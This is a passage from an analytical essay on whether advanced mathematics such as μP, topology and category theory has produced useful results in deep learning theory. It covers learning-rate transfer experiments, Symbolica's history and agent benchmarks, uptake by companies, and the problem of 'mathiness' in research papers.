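Physicists derive the gas laws by assuming infinitely many particles, and the laws describe real gases well. Theorists similarly let a network's width, the number of neurons in each layer, go to infinity. According to Simon and colleagues, early attempts produced a limit in which the weights and activations barely move during training. These tiny changes add up to a large change in the output, and the mathematics becomes as tractable as that of linear regression. But a network in this "lazy" limit learns no new features of its data, although real networks clearly do. Later researchers found a second limit, in which networks do learn features, by starting the last layer's weights at a smaller scale.

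The practical benefit came from working out how each layer's learning rate must change for wide networks to behave like narrower ones. A neuron adds up n terms, where n is the width of the layer below. At the start of training the weights are random, so positive and negative terms largely cancel and the sum grows like √n. Training adjusts each weight according to the activation that passes through it, so the adjustments reinforce one another and their combined effect grows like n. For example, 10,000 terms of size 1 add up to about 100 if their signs are random, but to 10,000 if their signs match. Standard initialization scales the weights for the random case, which keeps activations steady at first, but at a fixed learning rate each training step then has a larger effect in a wider network.

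Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, illustrate this with a linear network that has one input, n hidden neurons and one output:

$$f(x) = V^\top U x$$

In standard scaling, the entries of U start at a size of about 1 and those of V at about 1/√n. After one step with learning rate η, V has changed by ηsU and U by ηsV, where the number s depends on the error. Leaving out one minor term, the output changes by

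$$\eta s\,(U^\top U + V^\top V)\,x$$

Here $U^\top U$ is about n, because it sums n squares of size 1, and $V^\top V$ is about 1. The table shows each layer's contribution to the change in output for s = 1 and x = 1.

| Scaling | Output layer, n = 100 | Output layer, n = 10,000 | Input layer, n = 100 | Input layer, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, η = 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard, η = 1/n | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
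| Maximal update | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a fixed learning rate, a wide network's output explodes, so the best learning rate falls as the width n grows. No single rate suits both the input and output layers. Dividing the rate by n prevents the explosion but almost stops the input layer from learning, which in the infinite-width limit is the lazy regime.

Maximal update parametrisation, or μP, gives each layer its own scale so that the activations and their changes stay about the same size at any width. In this example, it starts V at a size of 1/n, divides V's learning rate by n and multiplies U's by n. The rules differ for Adam because it moves every weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. The hidden layers' learning rate has to fall as 1/n, while the embedding layer's should stay constant because this layer only looks up a stored vector for each word and does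 not sum across the width.

### The transfer experiments

If the best learning rate doesn't depend on width, developers can find it with a small model and use it for a large one. Yang and colleagues first confirmed that it does depend on width under standard scaling. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the best rate changed about tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192, and the narrow network's best rate gave very poor results in the wide one. Under μP, the best rate at width 128 was also best at width 8,192.

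They then tuned small versions of three language models and copied the settings to the full versions. The table gives losses on held-out text, so lower is better.

| Model | Parameters | Parameters of the small version | Original settings | Copied, standard scaling | Copied, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 13 million | 1.995 | training failed | 1.970 |
| BERT-large | 350 million | 13 million | 1.731 | training failed | 1.683 |
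| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 40 million | 2.03 | – | 1.98 |

For GPT-3, tuning took 7 per cent as much computation as the final training run, and the resulting model roughly matched the original 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. But Yang and colleagues report two flaws in the comparison. Their rerun of the original mistakenly used a different method of encoding word positions, and the μP model used more precise arithmetic because training kept failing without it. Part of the gain may have come from these differences.

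The fairest comparison used a small translation task, with the same amount of tuning computation for both methods and 25 repeats of the whole search. The median translation score was 35.33 with transfer and 35.00 with direct tuning. The bigger benefit of transfer was reliability. Its 25th-percentile score was 35.27, compared with 33.62 for direct tuning.

These results count as prediction and use under the four grades. The theory gave the scaling rules in advance, and the obvious baseline, simply copying the settings, failed. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025), Kosson, Welborn and colleagues list Falcon's and Cohere's language models among those trained with variants of μP, and think it likely that Llama 4 and Grok-2 used similar methods. A typical application is *Power Lines* (2025), in which Bergsma, Dey and colleagues tried 350 combinations of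 settings on a 39-million-parameter model and used the best for their larger models. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) extends the method to diffusion transformers, which generate images. The method has also failed, for example in *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), which uses networks to replace slow calculations in particle physics. Training became unstable there when the learning rate was transferred to large networks.

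### From infinite width to real networks

Yang and colleagues noted a puzzle about why their method works. A small model is useful for tuning only if its best learning rate is already close to that of an infinitely wide network. But if its predictions were equally close, there would be no reason to train the large model. The best settings must therefore stabilize at much smaller widths than the predictions do, which the theory did not explain. Simon and colleagues cite later evidence that a few statistics of the loss landscape stabilize at small widths and largely determine the best settings. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), Soufiane Hayou has given the first formal proof of transfer across width, but only for linear networks.

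The derivation of μP also depends on assumptions that real training violates. It keeps the number of training steps and the amount of data fixed as the width goes to infinity, but developers usually train for many more steps than a layer has neurons and give larger models more data. It also assumes that weight changes stay fully aligned with activations. Kosson and colleagues measured this alignment in language models and found that it held only briefly at the start of training.

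Kosson and colleagues attribute much of the later stability to weight decay, which multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. This shrinkage eventually balances the growth caused by training, and each step then changes the weights by a fraction proportional to √(ηλ). If a network becomes four times as wide, μP divides η by four, which halves the fraction. But several teams had found that learning rates transfer better if λ is also multiplied by four, which keeps the fraction the same. The recipe that works best therefore contradicts μP for most of training. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP acts mainly as an extra warm-up, a period of smaller steps at the start, and they could largely replace it with a stronger ordinary warm-up.

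Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, tested which part of μP matters most. With AdamW, μP differs from standard scaling in four ways, and they tried all 16 combinations on models of up to about a billion parameters. Their standard version divided every layer's learning rate by the width. Removing this division for the embedding layer alone was enough to match μP, while reducing the embedding layer's rate in μP made training unstable again. This fits the second row of the table for the linear network, where the input layer learns too slowly at a learning rate of 1/n. The theory was therefore right about the main problem, but most of its other corrections were unnecessary in these experiments, which used only one random start per configuration. The result is compatible with that of Kosson and colleagues, who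 studied the hidden layers, because Kalra and Barkeshli divided the hidden layers' rate by the width in every version.

A stronger baseline than copying settings is to measure the best learning rate at several sizes and extrapolate. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, did this for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word. They obtained the formula

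$$\eta = 38.46\; N^{-0.22}\, D^{-0.35}$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the model lowers the best rate by about 14 per cent, and doubling the data lowers it by about 22 per cent. A model with 4 billion parameters trained at the fitted rate scored 43.5 per cent on the MMLU knowledge test, against 42.2 per cent with μP, and 42.8 against 40.6 per cent on a Chinese equivalent. The fitted rate also did better at 12 billion parameters.

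Zhou and colleagues found that standard scaling no longer caused attention scores to explode in wide models. The explosion returned when they left out query-key normalisation, a recent addition that controls the size of the vectors attention compares. Newer architectures have thus removed one of the problems μP was meant to solve.

Their comparison is a weak test of transfer across width, though. Yang and colleagues had transferred settings to a GPT-3 model 16 times as wide as the small version. Zhou and colleagues tuned μP on a model with 2 billion parameters, and if the number of parameters grows with the square of the width, their 4-billion-parameter model was only about 1.4 times as wide. With so small a change in width, μP's lower scores may be due more to the rules for weight decay and longer training that Zhou and colleagues added from other work than to its rule for width.

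## Adoption by researchers, laboratories and companies

Uptake here means the use of a formalism's results by people who do not work on the formalism. Companies' use of μP and Muon to train language models is good evidence of uptake, because these companies have little reason to care whether the theory behind the methods is elegant. Outside users are harder to find for topology, category theory, sheaves and information geometry, and the usual ways of counting them are unreliable.

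### Measures of uptake

Citations are the easiest evidence of adoption to count. A reader of *Category Theorists in AI* (Baez, 2025), which describes who employs category theorists, commented that ten papers had cited *Topos and Stacks of Deep Neural Networks*, then almost four years old. Even a larger number would not prove much, because critics also cite the work they criticise. For example, the shuffling study that traced neural persistence mostly to the variance of the weights adds to the citations of neural persistence. Researchers in small fields also cite themselves, as when sheaf researchers test their own earlier designs.

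Workshops and grants show how many people are looking for applications, not how many have found one. ARIA, a British government research agency, has a £59 million programme that aims to make AI safe using mathematical proofs and scientific models of the world. Baez lists nine category theory projects among those it funds. In August 2025, about 50 category theorists and software engineers met in Bristol to discuss the programme's subject. Most of the nine projects develop languages for describing systems and probabilities, and none aims to explain how a trained network works.

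Even small download counts can overstate the adoption of topological methods. In June 2026, the page of BluelightAI, a company that makes topological software, showed 719 and 19 downloads for its two published models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Both models are auxiliary networks for interpreting language models and contain no topology themselves, so the people who downloaded them may not have been interested in topology.

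A mention in a laboratory's technical report is stronger evidence of adoption, because the laboratory wastes a training run if it chooses a bad method. DeepSeek's mention of Muon is one example. But laboratories keep many methods secret, so a formalism's absence from their reports is only weak evidence that nobody uses it.

These figures measure different things, and none covers all four formalisms. A survey of the whole field is a rough substitute, because writing one requires the same decision about every approach, namely whether to include it.

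### The 2026 survey's list of approaches

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues set out several routes to a theory of deep learning besides their own. They have entries for statistical learning theory, information theory, the physics of learning, neuroscience, singular learning theory, attempts to make trial and error more systematic, and mechanistic interpretability, which studies the mechanisms inside trained networks. None of the four formalisms has an entry. (Information theory here means the idea that a network learns by compressing its data, and is a separate subject from information geometry.)

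The selection reflects what the 14 authors want from a theory. They argue for a "learning mechanics", modelled on physics, that predicts average quantities over the course of training, and they acknowledge that the physics tradition largely shaped their view. Category theory mostly describes architectures, and topologists often study activations after training, so neither fits this aim well. Singular learning theory fits better, and Simon and colleagues think its supporters want the same kind of theory but use different tools.

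Equivariant networks also have no entry, despite their success in chemistry, so a missing entry does not mean that a formalism is useless. Symmetry appears elsewhere in the survey because it leads to quantitative laws. In the network $w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x)$ from Dinh's counterexample, the rescaling symmetry keeps $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ constant as long as gradient descent takes tiny steps. If the two weights start equal, this difference stays at 0, so training cannot reach (10, 0.1), where it is 99.99.

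The survey also cites the rings of days and months in language models among the discoveries that have stimulated theory. This recognition is not quite independent, since Eric Michaud co-wrote both the survey and the study that found the rings. That study used PCA, so the discovery can't be credited to persistent homology. The survey comes closest to mentioning information geometry when it mentions Shampoo and Muon, which are only loosely connected to the field.

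### Symbolica

The boldest promises for category theory came from Symbolica, a company that the former Tesla engineer George Morgan founded in 2022. In the online discussion *Any thoughts on Symbolica?*, its research leads Paul Lessard and Bruno Gavranović explained that the first $2 million was for a different approach, symbolic reasoning by hypergraph rewriting. A hypergraph is a network whose links can join more than two nodes, and rewriting repeatedly replaces one pattern of links with another according to fixed rules. Symbolica hoped this would make learning more efficient, but Lessard and Gavranović say the approach proved unviable. The company turned to categorical deep learning after Gavranović finished the thesis on the subject, and its staff wrote the position paper with researchers at Google DeepMind.

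In April 2024, Symbolica announced a new round of funding led by Vinod Khosla's firm. Tong, in *Symbolica raises $31 million to develop AI systems to compete with OpenAI*, reports $31 million. Goldman (2024), in *Vinod Khosla is betting on a former Tesla autopilot engineer who quit*, reports $33 million, which probably includes the earlier $2 million. Goldman also writes that the earlier money was meant to prove the value of category theory, which contradicts the research leads' account.

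Morgan told Goldman that Symbolica would build "an entire class of models that outperform the transformer". *Early OpenAI investor bets on alternative Sam Altman’s approach to AI* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that Morgan also promised models that would need much less computing power, would not make things up and would make decisions people could understand. Customers would state their constraints, and Symbolica would build an architecture that was sure to meet them.

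The position paper contained no experiments to support this. Khosla admitted that he did not understand the paper, but reasoned that an idea that attracts very clever people must be important. Lessard and Gavranović say that investors were also attracted by a text model on which Symbolica's engineers had made progress independently. The size of the investment is therefore not even clear evidence that investors believed in category theory.

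The alliance did not last. Baez, who calls the story a cautionary tale, reports that Morgan was never fully convinced by category theory and still wanted to pursue hypergraphs. After continued disagreements, Morgan fired some of the category theorists and another resigned. This account may be incomplete, because Baez has many friends in the field and non-disclosure agreements prevent those who left from discussing it publicly.

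Symbolica's current product is Agentica, a framework in which existing language models write and run code. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) describes a test on ARC-AGI-2, a collection of puzzles in which the solver must find the rule connecting a few pairs of input and output. The language model writes a Python program for the rule, runs it on the examples and revises it if the results are wrong. It can also start up to nine further agents to work on parts of the problem. The table gives percentage scores on the 120 public puzzles.

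| Language model | Alone | With Agentica | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.03 | 85.28 | 6.25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.33 | 70.27 | 16.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.15 | 49.58 | 21.43 |

The best result cost $6.94 per puzzle, up from $3.81. Symbolica's charts show a higher score of 59.81 for GPT-5.2 alone, but that score covers only 107 of the puzzles.

Letting a language model test its ideas in code clearly helps. But the experiment does not test a categorical architecture, because the reasoning is done by transformers, the design Symbolica had promised to outperform. Category theory may not have contributed much to the framework either. Symbolica cites a simpler Python set-up by Chakravorty and others, in which agents could not start further agents. It scored 68.33 per cent, apparently also with GPT-5.2. If so, it achieved 15 points of Agentica's 17-point improvement, and the remaining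 difference is about two puzzles. Symbolica's *Intelligence, Redefined* links Agentica to category theory through its use of types and composition, but programmers have long used both without category theory.

The result is not evidence against the mathematics either. In 2026, Symbolica's *Neural + Symbolic* still described a "proprietary non-LLM categorical architecture" for writing programs, and acknowledged that the company had not solved the general problem and might never do so. All five posts on Symbolica's blog from December 2025 to March 2026 are about Agentica, and none reports a result from the categorical architecture. This is a disappointing record for the company two years after Morgan's promises, but researchers would have learned more about the mathematics from a published failure.

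Agentica's lead on a newer test, ARC-AGI-3, disappeared within months as models and rival set-ups improved. The test consists of games whose rules the player has to discover. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Agentica scored 36.08 per cent on the public games with Opus 4.6, which scored about 0.2 per cent on its own. In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, a discussion started by the user lairv, the test's creator François Chollet objected that the instructions to the agents were specific to this test. By the end of July, three other set-ups on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* had scored between 99 and 100 per cent on the public games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model scored 62.7 per cent on non-public games with a minimal set-up, and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own tools for managing long conversations.

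*Calculus of intelligence* (Yuan and Yao, 2026) also applies category theory to agents. It represents a task as the space of all valid plans for it, and uses a sheaf condition to require that solutions to overlapping parts agree. Andrew Yao won the Turing Award for work on the theory of computation, so interest in this approach extends beyond the researchers who usually work on it. The formalism organises agents' work but does not explain the neural networks inside them.

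### Ayasdi and BluelightAI

Companies began paying for topological data analysis earlier, but mainly to analyse data unrelated to neural networks. The Stanford mathematician Gunnar Carlsson co-founded Ayasdi, which sold software based on it. *HSBC Is Teaming With This AI Startup to Fight Money Laundering* (Reuters, 2017) reports that the bank brought in Ayasdi to automate investigations that had occupied thousands of people. In September 2019, Ayasdi's new owner, SymphonyAI, announced that HSBC had cut both false alarms and the number of investigations by more than 20 per cent. This is real adoption, because HSBC's investigators had no stake in topology. But the figure comes from the seller, and SymphonyAI does not compare the software with ordinary clustering, which would show how much the topology contributed.

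SymphonyAI bought Ayasdi in April 2019. That month, Carlsson (2019) reported in *Using topological data analysis to understand, build, and improve neural networks* that topological methods made training about twice as fast on the MNIST digits. On SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, training was about 3.5 times as fast up to 80 per cent accuracy and 2.5 to 3 times as fast after that. Carlsson suggested that the standard method might never reach the highest accuracies, and said that the work "illuminates the black box of neural nets". The speed-ups were apparently measured in batches of training data, which would leave out the time needed for the topological analysis.

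*Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that Mapper arranged the weights in the first two layers of VGG16, an image classifier, in a circle of simple edge detectors that differ in the direction of the edge they respond to. Later layers added detectors for lines, crossings and bull's-eyes. Simon and colleagues cite a 2014 study for edge detectors in such networks, so the circle neatly describes something already known. One could test whether topology is responsible for a speed-up by giving an ordinary network a set of textbook edge filters at the start of training.

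After the sale, Ayasdi concentrated on banks. Its *Innovation transformation growth and resiliency* describes a new focus on money laundering, terrorist funding and fraud, and SymphonyAI later sold software against financial crime under the name Sensa. BluelightAI now argues for the commercial value of using topology inside networks. Its staff include Jakob Hansen, who co-wrote the first paper on sheaf networks, so the company is not an outside user of this kind of mathematics.

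BluelightAI's *Mapping concept evolution*, from February 2026, works with more than 573,000 features from two small language models in the Qwen3 family. Its method has two main steps:

1. Draw a graph in which features that tend to be active together share a node or lie in neighbouring nodes, and pick a group of two to five related features.
2. Search all earlier layers for the features whose weights most strongly promote that group, ignoring features that are rarely active.

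For a group in layer 12 that responds to error handling in code, the search found features for mild and severe medical conditions in layer 9, for checking results in layer 10 and for fixing problems in layer 11. BluelightAI interprets these as the steps by which the model builds the concept of a software error. This interpretation is plausible, but with a long list of strongly connected features, it could be easy to choose the ones that fit. A better test would be to switch off the medical features and see whether the model gets worse at handling errors in code.

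Only the first step uses topology, because the backward search uses the weights directly. BluelightAI argues that ordinary clustering forces features into rigid groups, whereas its graphs preserve the transitions between them. Clustering methods that allow overlapping groups also avoid this problem, but the post does not compare the graphs with them. In *Cross layer transcoders for the Qwen3 LLM family*, the company says it has only anecdotal evidence that its features are clearer than those in other analyses. These aims are more modest than Carlsson's in 2019, since a tool for exploring a network can be useful without speeding up its training.

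### The argument from delayed adoption

Supporters can reply that adoption often comes late, as it did for convolutional networks. Rieck warns reviewers not to confuse a method's speed on today's machines with how its computing requirements grow in principle, since a reviewer in the 1980s could have foreseen steadily faster computers but not graphics processors.

Faster hardware may help persistent homology less than it helps convolutional networks. For a convolutional network of fixed size, the time needed for one pass through the training data is proportional to the number of images, so a machine a thousand times as fast can process a thousand times as many images in the same time. To find loops, persistent homology needs triangles, whose number can grow with the cube of the number of points. If the program has to process every triangle, the faster machine can handle at most about ten times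 as many points. Programs that stop at a small scale avoid most of the triangles, so topology may gain more from better algorithms than from better hardware.

Convolutional networks already worked on small problems before faster hardware extended them to larger ones, and banks were using them to read cheques in the 1990s. By contrast, simpler methods matched or beat some of the newer ones on small problems, and faster hardware would not reverse those results. The variance of the weights was about as good as neural persistence for deciding when to stop training, and K-FAC beat the exact natural gradient on a dataset small enough to compute both.

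The analogy fits better where the main obstacle is the amount of computation required, as it is for computing the homology of large sets of activations. It may also fit Symbolica's categorical architecture, but nobody outside the company can tell. In *Any thoughts on Symbolica?*, one participant expected the company to fail because of the "Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton's argument that general methods that use growing computing power eventually outperform methods built on human knowledge of the problem. Another replied that this did not strictly apply, since Symbolica's models also learn from data and might improve with more computation. Symbolica could test this by training its architecture and a transformer at several sizes and comparing how quickly their losses fall as the models get larger.

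Other laboratories could try Rieck's own examples now, without waiting for new hardware. Rieck describes the network built from differential forms as tiny by modern standards and easy to train on ordinary machines, and the group has already measured intrinsic dimension in large language models.

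## Features that separate productive from decorative mathematics

Few of the results described so far have been used outside their own field, yet papers on all four formalisms keep appearing. One possible reason is that mathematics can make research look deeper without making it more informative.

### Mathiness

Romer (2015) named this problem "mathiness" in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth*. Mathiness mixes words and symbols as real theory does, but leaves room for slippage between their meanings. For example, a symbol may have an exact definition while the everyday word attached to it suggests much more.

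Romer feared that mathiness would drive out good theory, much as bad used cars can push good ones off the market. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one offer an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling. If readers can't tell careful theory from mathiness, careful theorists get no reward for their extra work. Romer wrote about growth theory, but suggested in *My Paper "Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth"* that economists look next at theories of economic fluctuations. The danger is smaller with neural networks, because readers can test many claims without following the proofs. Girrbach and colleagues, for instance, found the main weakness of neural persistence by shuffling weights.

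*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) applied the term "mathiness" to machine learning. Early in Lipton's doctorate, an experienced colleague advised adding equations to a paper, because reviewers tend to take them as a sign of technical depth even when they are hard to follow. One symptom of mathiness is the spurious theorem, which lends authority to an experimental paper without supporting its main claim. Steinhardt admits to having written one such passage, on "staged strong Doeblin chains". The paper that introduced the Adam optimiser contains a theorem about convex losses, but it is mainly about neural networks, whose losses are not convex. Other researchers later found an error in the proof, but Adam became the standard optimiser anyway. Lipton and Steinhardt were writing for a workshop debate and do not claim to be balanced. They give examples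 of mathiness but do not estimate how common it is.

Readers can also take a correct theorem to show more than it does. Bodnar and colleagues' summary of their separation theorem suggests progress towards classifying nodes, but the proof for two classes needs the correct labels. Readers could easily take the correlation between persistent homology dimension and the generalisation gap as confirmation of the theorem relating the two, but that theorem gives only an upper bound on the gap.

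### How equations affect readers

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested whether a meaningless equation makes research look better. The participants were 200 American adults, recruited online, who had postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research reports. Each rated two real abstracts from 0 to 100, one about food sharing among foragers and one about how a criminal record affects job seekers. Eriksson added a sentence to the foraging abstract for half the participants and to the other abstract for the rest. It announced a mathematical model of "sequential effects":

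$$TPP = T_0 - fT_0d_f^2 - fT_Pd_f$$

The equation came from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and neither abstract mentions anything that its symbols could stand for.

On average, participants rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher than the one without. The gap was 6.6 points among the 84 people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences, and 13.9 among the 31 with degrees in other fields such as education. The 69 with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated it 1.3 points lower than the one without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who had read more than 100 reports were at least as impressed as those who had read between 10 and 100.

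Most machine-learning researchers would belong to the group that showed no effect. However, they are more likely to meet a correct but irrelevant theorem than pure nonsense, and Eriksson did not test the effect of such theorems. The result applies more directly to people outside the field, such as investors like Khosla, who backed Symbolica despite not understanding its position paper. Eriksson also warns that the groups may have differed in more than their mathematical training.

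Equations may put off people who could use the research. *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists* (Fawcett and Higginson, 2012) examined all 649 papers that three leading journals of ecology and evolution published in 1998. It counted the equations on each page and the citations each paper had received by May 2011, excluding self-citations. It classed a citing paper as theoretical if its title or abstract contained the word "model" (apart from some experimental uses), a rule that was right for 84.5 per cent of a checked sample.

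Fawcett and Higginson found that each additional equation per page in the main text was associated with 28 per cent fewer citations overall and 35 per cent fewer from non-theoretical papers. Citations from theoretical papers did not fall. They found no effect of equations in appendices and suggest moving equations there, but their estimate for appendices is too imprecise to rule out a one-third fall in citations.

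Such data cannot show that equations put readers off, because papers full of equations may address questions that interest fewer biologists. The same doubt arose in physics. Jonathan Kollmer and others argued from graphs of citation data that physicists do not avoid papers with many equations. *Comment on 'Are physicists afraid of mathematics?'* (Higginson and Fawcett, 2016) analysed the same data statistically and found that these papers did get fewer citations. *Reply to Comment on 'Are physicists afraid of mathematics?'* (Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas, 2016) answered that citation trends are not reliable enough to blame mathematics, which is a fair objection to both studies.

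Evidence on whether mathematics makes machine learning papers easier to reproduce is mixed. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019) found that attempts to reproduce a paper succeeded less often when it had more equations per page. The most readable papers averaged 2.25 equations per page, and the others between 3.6 and 3.9. A follow-up on how long reproduction took, *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020), found that papers with no equations did badly. Having up to five equations per page was associated with faster reproduction, as was having more proofs, up to about one every two pages. Some mathematics probably helps readers reproduce a method.

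Reviewers seem to favor papers with more equations. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) found that such papers got higher scores for contribution but barely higher scores for novelty. This may be because better papers contain more equations. But if reviewers reward equations and potential users avoid them, a formalism could lead to many publications and still have few outside users.

### Six questions about a result

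A reader who can't follow a proof can still ask what the result does:

1. Does it predict a number that could be wrong? If a theory fits every possible outcome of an experiment, the experiment can't support it.
2. Does it beat the simplest baseline? The Gradient's article reports that the homology of a network's weights can reliably predict when to stop training. Even where this is true, the variance of the weights works about as well.
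3. Can anyone compute it on a real network? Nobody knows how to measure the constant M in the bound for persistent homology dimension, so nobody can check whether the bound is informative.
4. Does anything new remain after translation into ordinary linear algebra? The theorem that backpropagation is a functor becomes the chain rule, which was already known. The μP rule for learning rates becomes a statement about how fast sums grow with width, and it is still a new rule.
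5. Did an observed phenomenon shape it? Theorists looked beyond the lazy infinite-width limit because real networks learn features and networks in that limit do not.
6. Do outsiders use it?

The "edge of stability", which Simon and colleagues describe, is a good example of a number that could be wrong. On the bowl-shaped loss ½hw², with curvature h, gradient descent with learning rate η gives

$$w_{t+1} = (1 - \eta h)\,w_t$$

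If h is greater than 2/η, the factor in brackets is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. In real networks trained on the full dataset at each step, the largest curvature tends to rise to about 2/η and then stay there. This value is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01 and 100 for a rate of 0.02, so anyone can test the rule by changing the learning rate. Later theory explained that training does not diverge because the oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions. It is less clear why the curvature rises, and Simon and colleagues list this as an open problem for realistic networks.

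### The questions applied to nine results

The table applies the questions, in the same order, to nine results from earlier sections. The last column gives the highest of the four grades each result has reached.

| Result | Number | Baseline | Computable | New content | Phenomenon | Outsiders | Grade so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| μP learning-rate rule | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | use |
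| Equivariant layers for molecules | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | use |
| Muon | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | use |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | yes | mostly | yes | yes | no | some | prediction |
| Width-three limit on linked rings | yes | yes | small data only | yes | partly | none found | prediction |
| Sheaf networks | yes | artificial data only | yes | yes | yes | none found | prediction |
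| Learning coefficient | yes | not yet | roughly | partly | no | none found | description |
| Neural persistence | no | no | yes | hardly any | no | none found | description |
| Backpropagation as a functor | no | no | yes | no | no | none found | restatement |

The baseline and outsider columns agree with the grades by definition, because a prediction has to beat a baseline and the top grade requires outside users. The other four questions are more useful, since people can ask them before a result has had time to spread.

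Computability hardly distinguishes productive from decorative mathematics, and is at most a requirement for practical use. Neural persistence is easy to compute, and Cruttwell's team trained a digit classifier with software based on the categorical account of backpropagation.

Starting from an observed phenomenon does not reliably show that the mathematics will be productive either. Sheaf networks were motivated by oversmoothing, a real problem in deep graph networks, but they lost to the strongest baseline on all 14 datasets in the 2026 benchmark. Influence functions have been productive, though they came from robust statistics, long before anyone wanted to trace a language model's behaviour to its training data.

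Checking whether a theory predicts a number that could be wrong is no more reliable a test. Equivariant layers and Muon would have failed it because their theories did not predict how much data or computation they would save. The learning coefficient would have done better, although it has not gone beyond description. An obvious prediction can also pass, such as Bosca and Ghrist's correct but unsurprising one about their learning rate.

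The feature that best separates productive from decorative mathematics is whether anything new remains after a result is translated into linear algebra. Something new remains in all six results that reached prediction or use, but only partly or hardly at all in the other three. For neural persistence, however, this became clear only in 2023, when Girrbach and colleagues showed how closely it follows the variance of the weights, so a reader in 2018 could reasonably have expected it to contain something new.

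### Where the questions mislead

Ideas that take years to prove useful fail most of these questions at first. Rieck's argument for patience implies that convolutional networks had few outside users for years after 1989. Bernhard Riemann laid the foundations for the geometry of curved spaces in 1854, 61 years before Einstein used it in general relativity, so no gravitational observation shaped it.

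The Gradient article expresses hope that geometry and topology will play a similar role in deep learning, but acknowledges that mathematically principled designs have recently brought only marginal improvements. It describes tools built for deep learning's own problems as more promising. One example is the study of linear mode connectivity, or whether loss stays low along a straight line between two trained networks' weights. This view favors letting observed phenomena shape the mathematics, though the comparison with Riemann supports developing the mathematics first.

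A tool can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with its theory. K-FAC beat gradient descent, but Benzing traced this to a form of damping that made it behave like a different method. Kosson and colleagues found that μP acts mainly as an extra warm-up, which differs from the explanation in its derivation. Adam's success did not depend on its proof, which was faulty. The baseline and outsider questions therefore evaluate the tool, and the mathematics needs a separate test that changes the specific ingredient that should matter according to the theory. Liu did this with sheaf networks by replacing their learned maps.

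Sometimes a formalism helps people find a result that can then be stated without it. One example is the condition on messages in graph networks that grew out of Dudzik and Veličković's categorical study. Even if engineers adopted this condition, their code would contain no categorical terms. It is hard to tell how much credit the formalism deserves in such cases, because someone might have found the same result without it. The best evidence for giving it credit would be that others had worked on the problem for some time and missed the answer.

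Nine results are also too few to establish a rule. If the answers to a question were coin tosses, they would match the division between the six stronger and three weaker results in at least eight of the nine cases about 2 per cent of the time. With four questions, the chance that at least one matches this closely is about 8 per cent. In practice the risk is greater, because someone who writes the questions after learning the outcomes can word them to fit.

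The sample is also biased, because it contains only results that attracted enough attention for others to examine them. A fairer test would be to answer the questions for new results today and compare the answers with how widely those results are used in ten years.

### Advice for a theory of deep learning

Simon and colleagues set out seven things they want from their proposed "learning mechanics". It should be:

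- fundamental, starting from a first-principles description of training;
- mathematical, making quantitative statements;
- predictive, with simple and repeatable experiments to support its claims;
- comprehensive, covering training, activations and final weights in one picture;
- intuitive, preferring simple insight to technical complexity;
- useful, for instance by greatly reducing the need to tune settings by trial and error;
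- humble, stating clearly where it stops applying.

These are aims for a mature theory, so they are too demanding for a single result. μP, for example, is useful and predictive, but it covers only a small part of training, and its derivation rests on assumptions that real training violates. None of the seven aims explicitly requires a comparison with a simpler method, which is a serious omission. Repeatable experiments supported the link between persistent homology dimension and generalisation, but the weight norm tracked the generalisation gap more closely. Humility is a useful addition to the six questions. The theorem on linked rings, for example, specifies the widths and activation functions it covers, so users know when it does not apply.

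Their more practical advice to newcomers is to run experiments often, ideally in every paper, and to look for simple ideas that other people can build on. They also suggest trying several problems before specialising, finding collaborators, and learning the standard tools of older fields, such as statistical physics and random matrix theory. They warn that conference reviewers may disagree, because reviewing tends to reward technical complexity over simplicity. Lipton's colleague had described reviewing in much the same way years earlier.

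Simon and colleagues advise theorists to value understanding above benchmark scores and not to tack an engineering benefit onto a scientific paper. They argue that doing so usually weakens the science without changing practice. This advice conflicts with judging mathematics by its use, and a category theorist could fairly cite it to defend work that improves no benchmark. But they also call for experiments, and most of the categorical work includes no experiment that could have contradicted it.

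### Explanation without causes

Philosophers have raised a more basic objection to judging mathematics by prediction and use. Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, argues that topology can explain why a network behaves as it does without describing the causes of that behaviour. The argument builds on the philosopher Daniel Kostić's account, in which a topological property explains a fact if the fact would have differed had the property differed, and if citing the property answers the question someone is asking. A mathematical proof can establish this dependence, as can an experiment.

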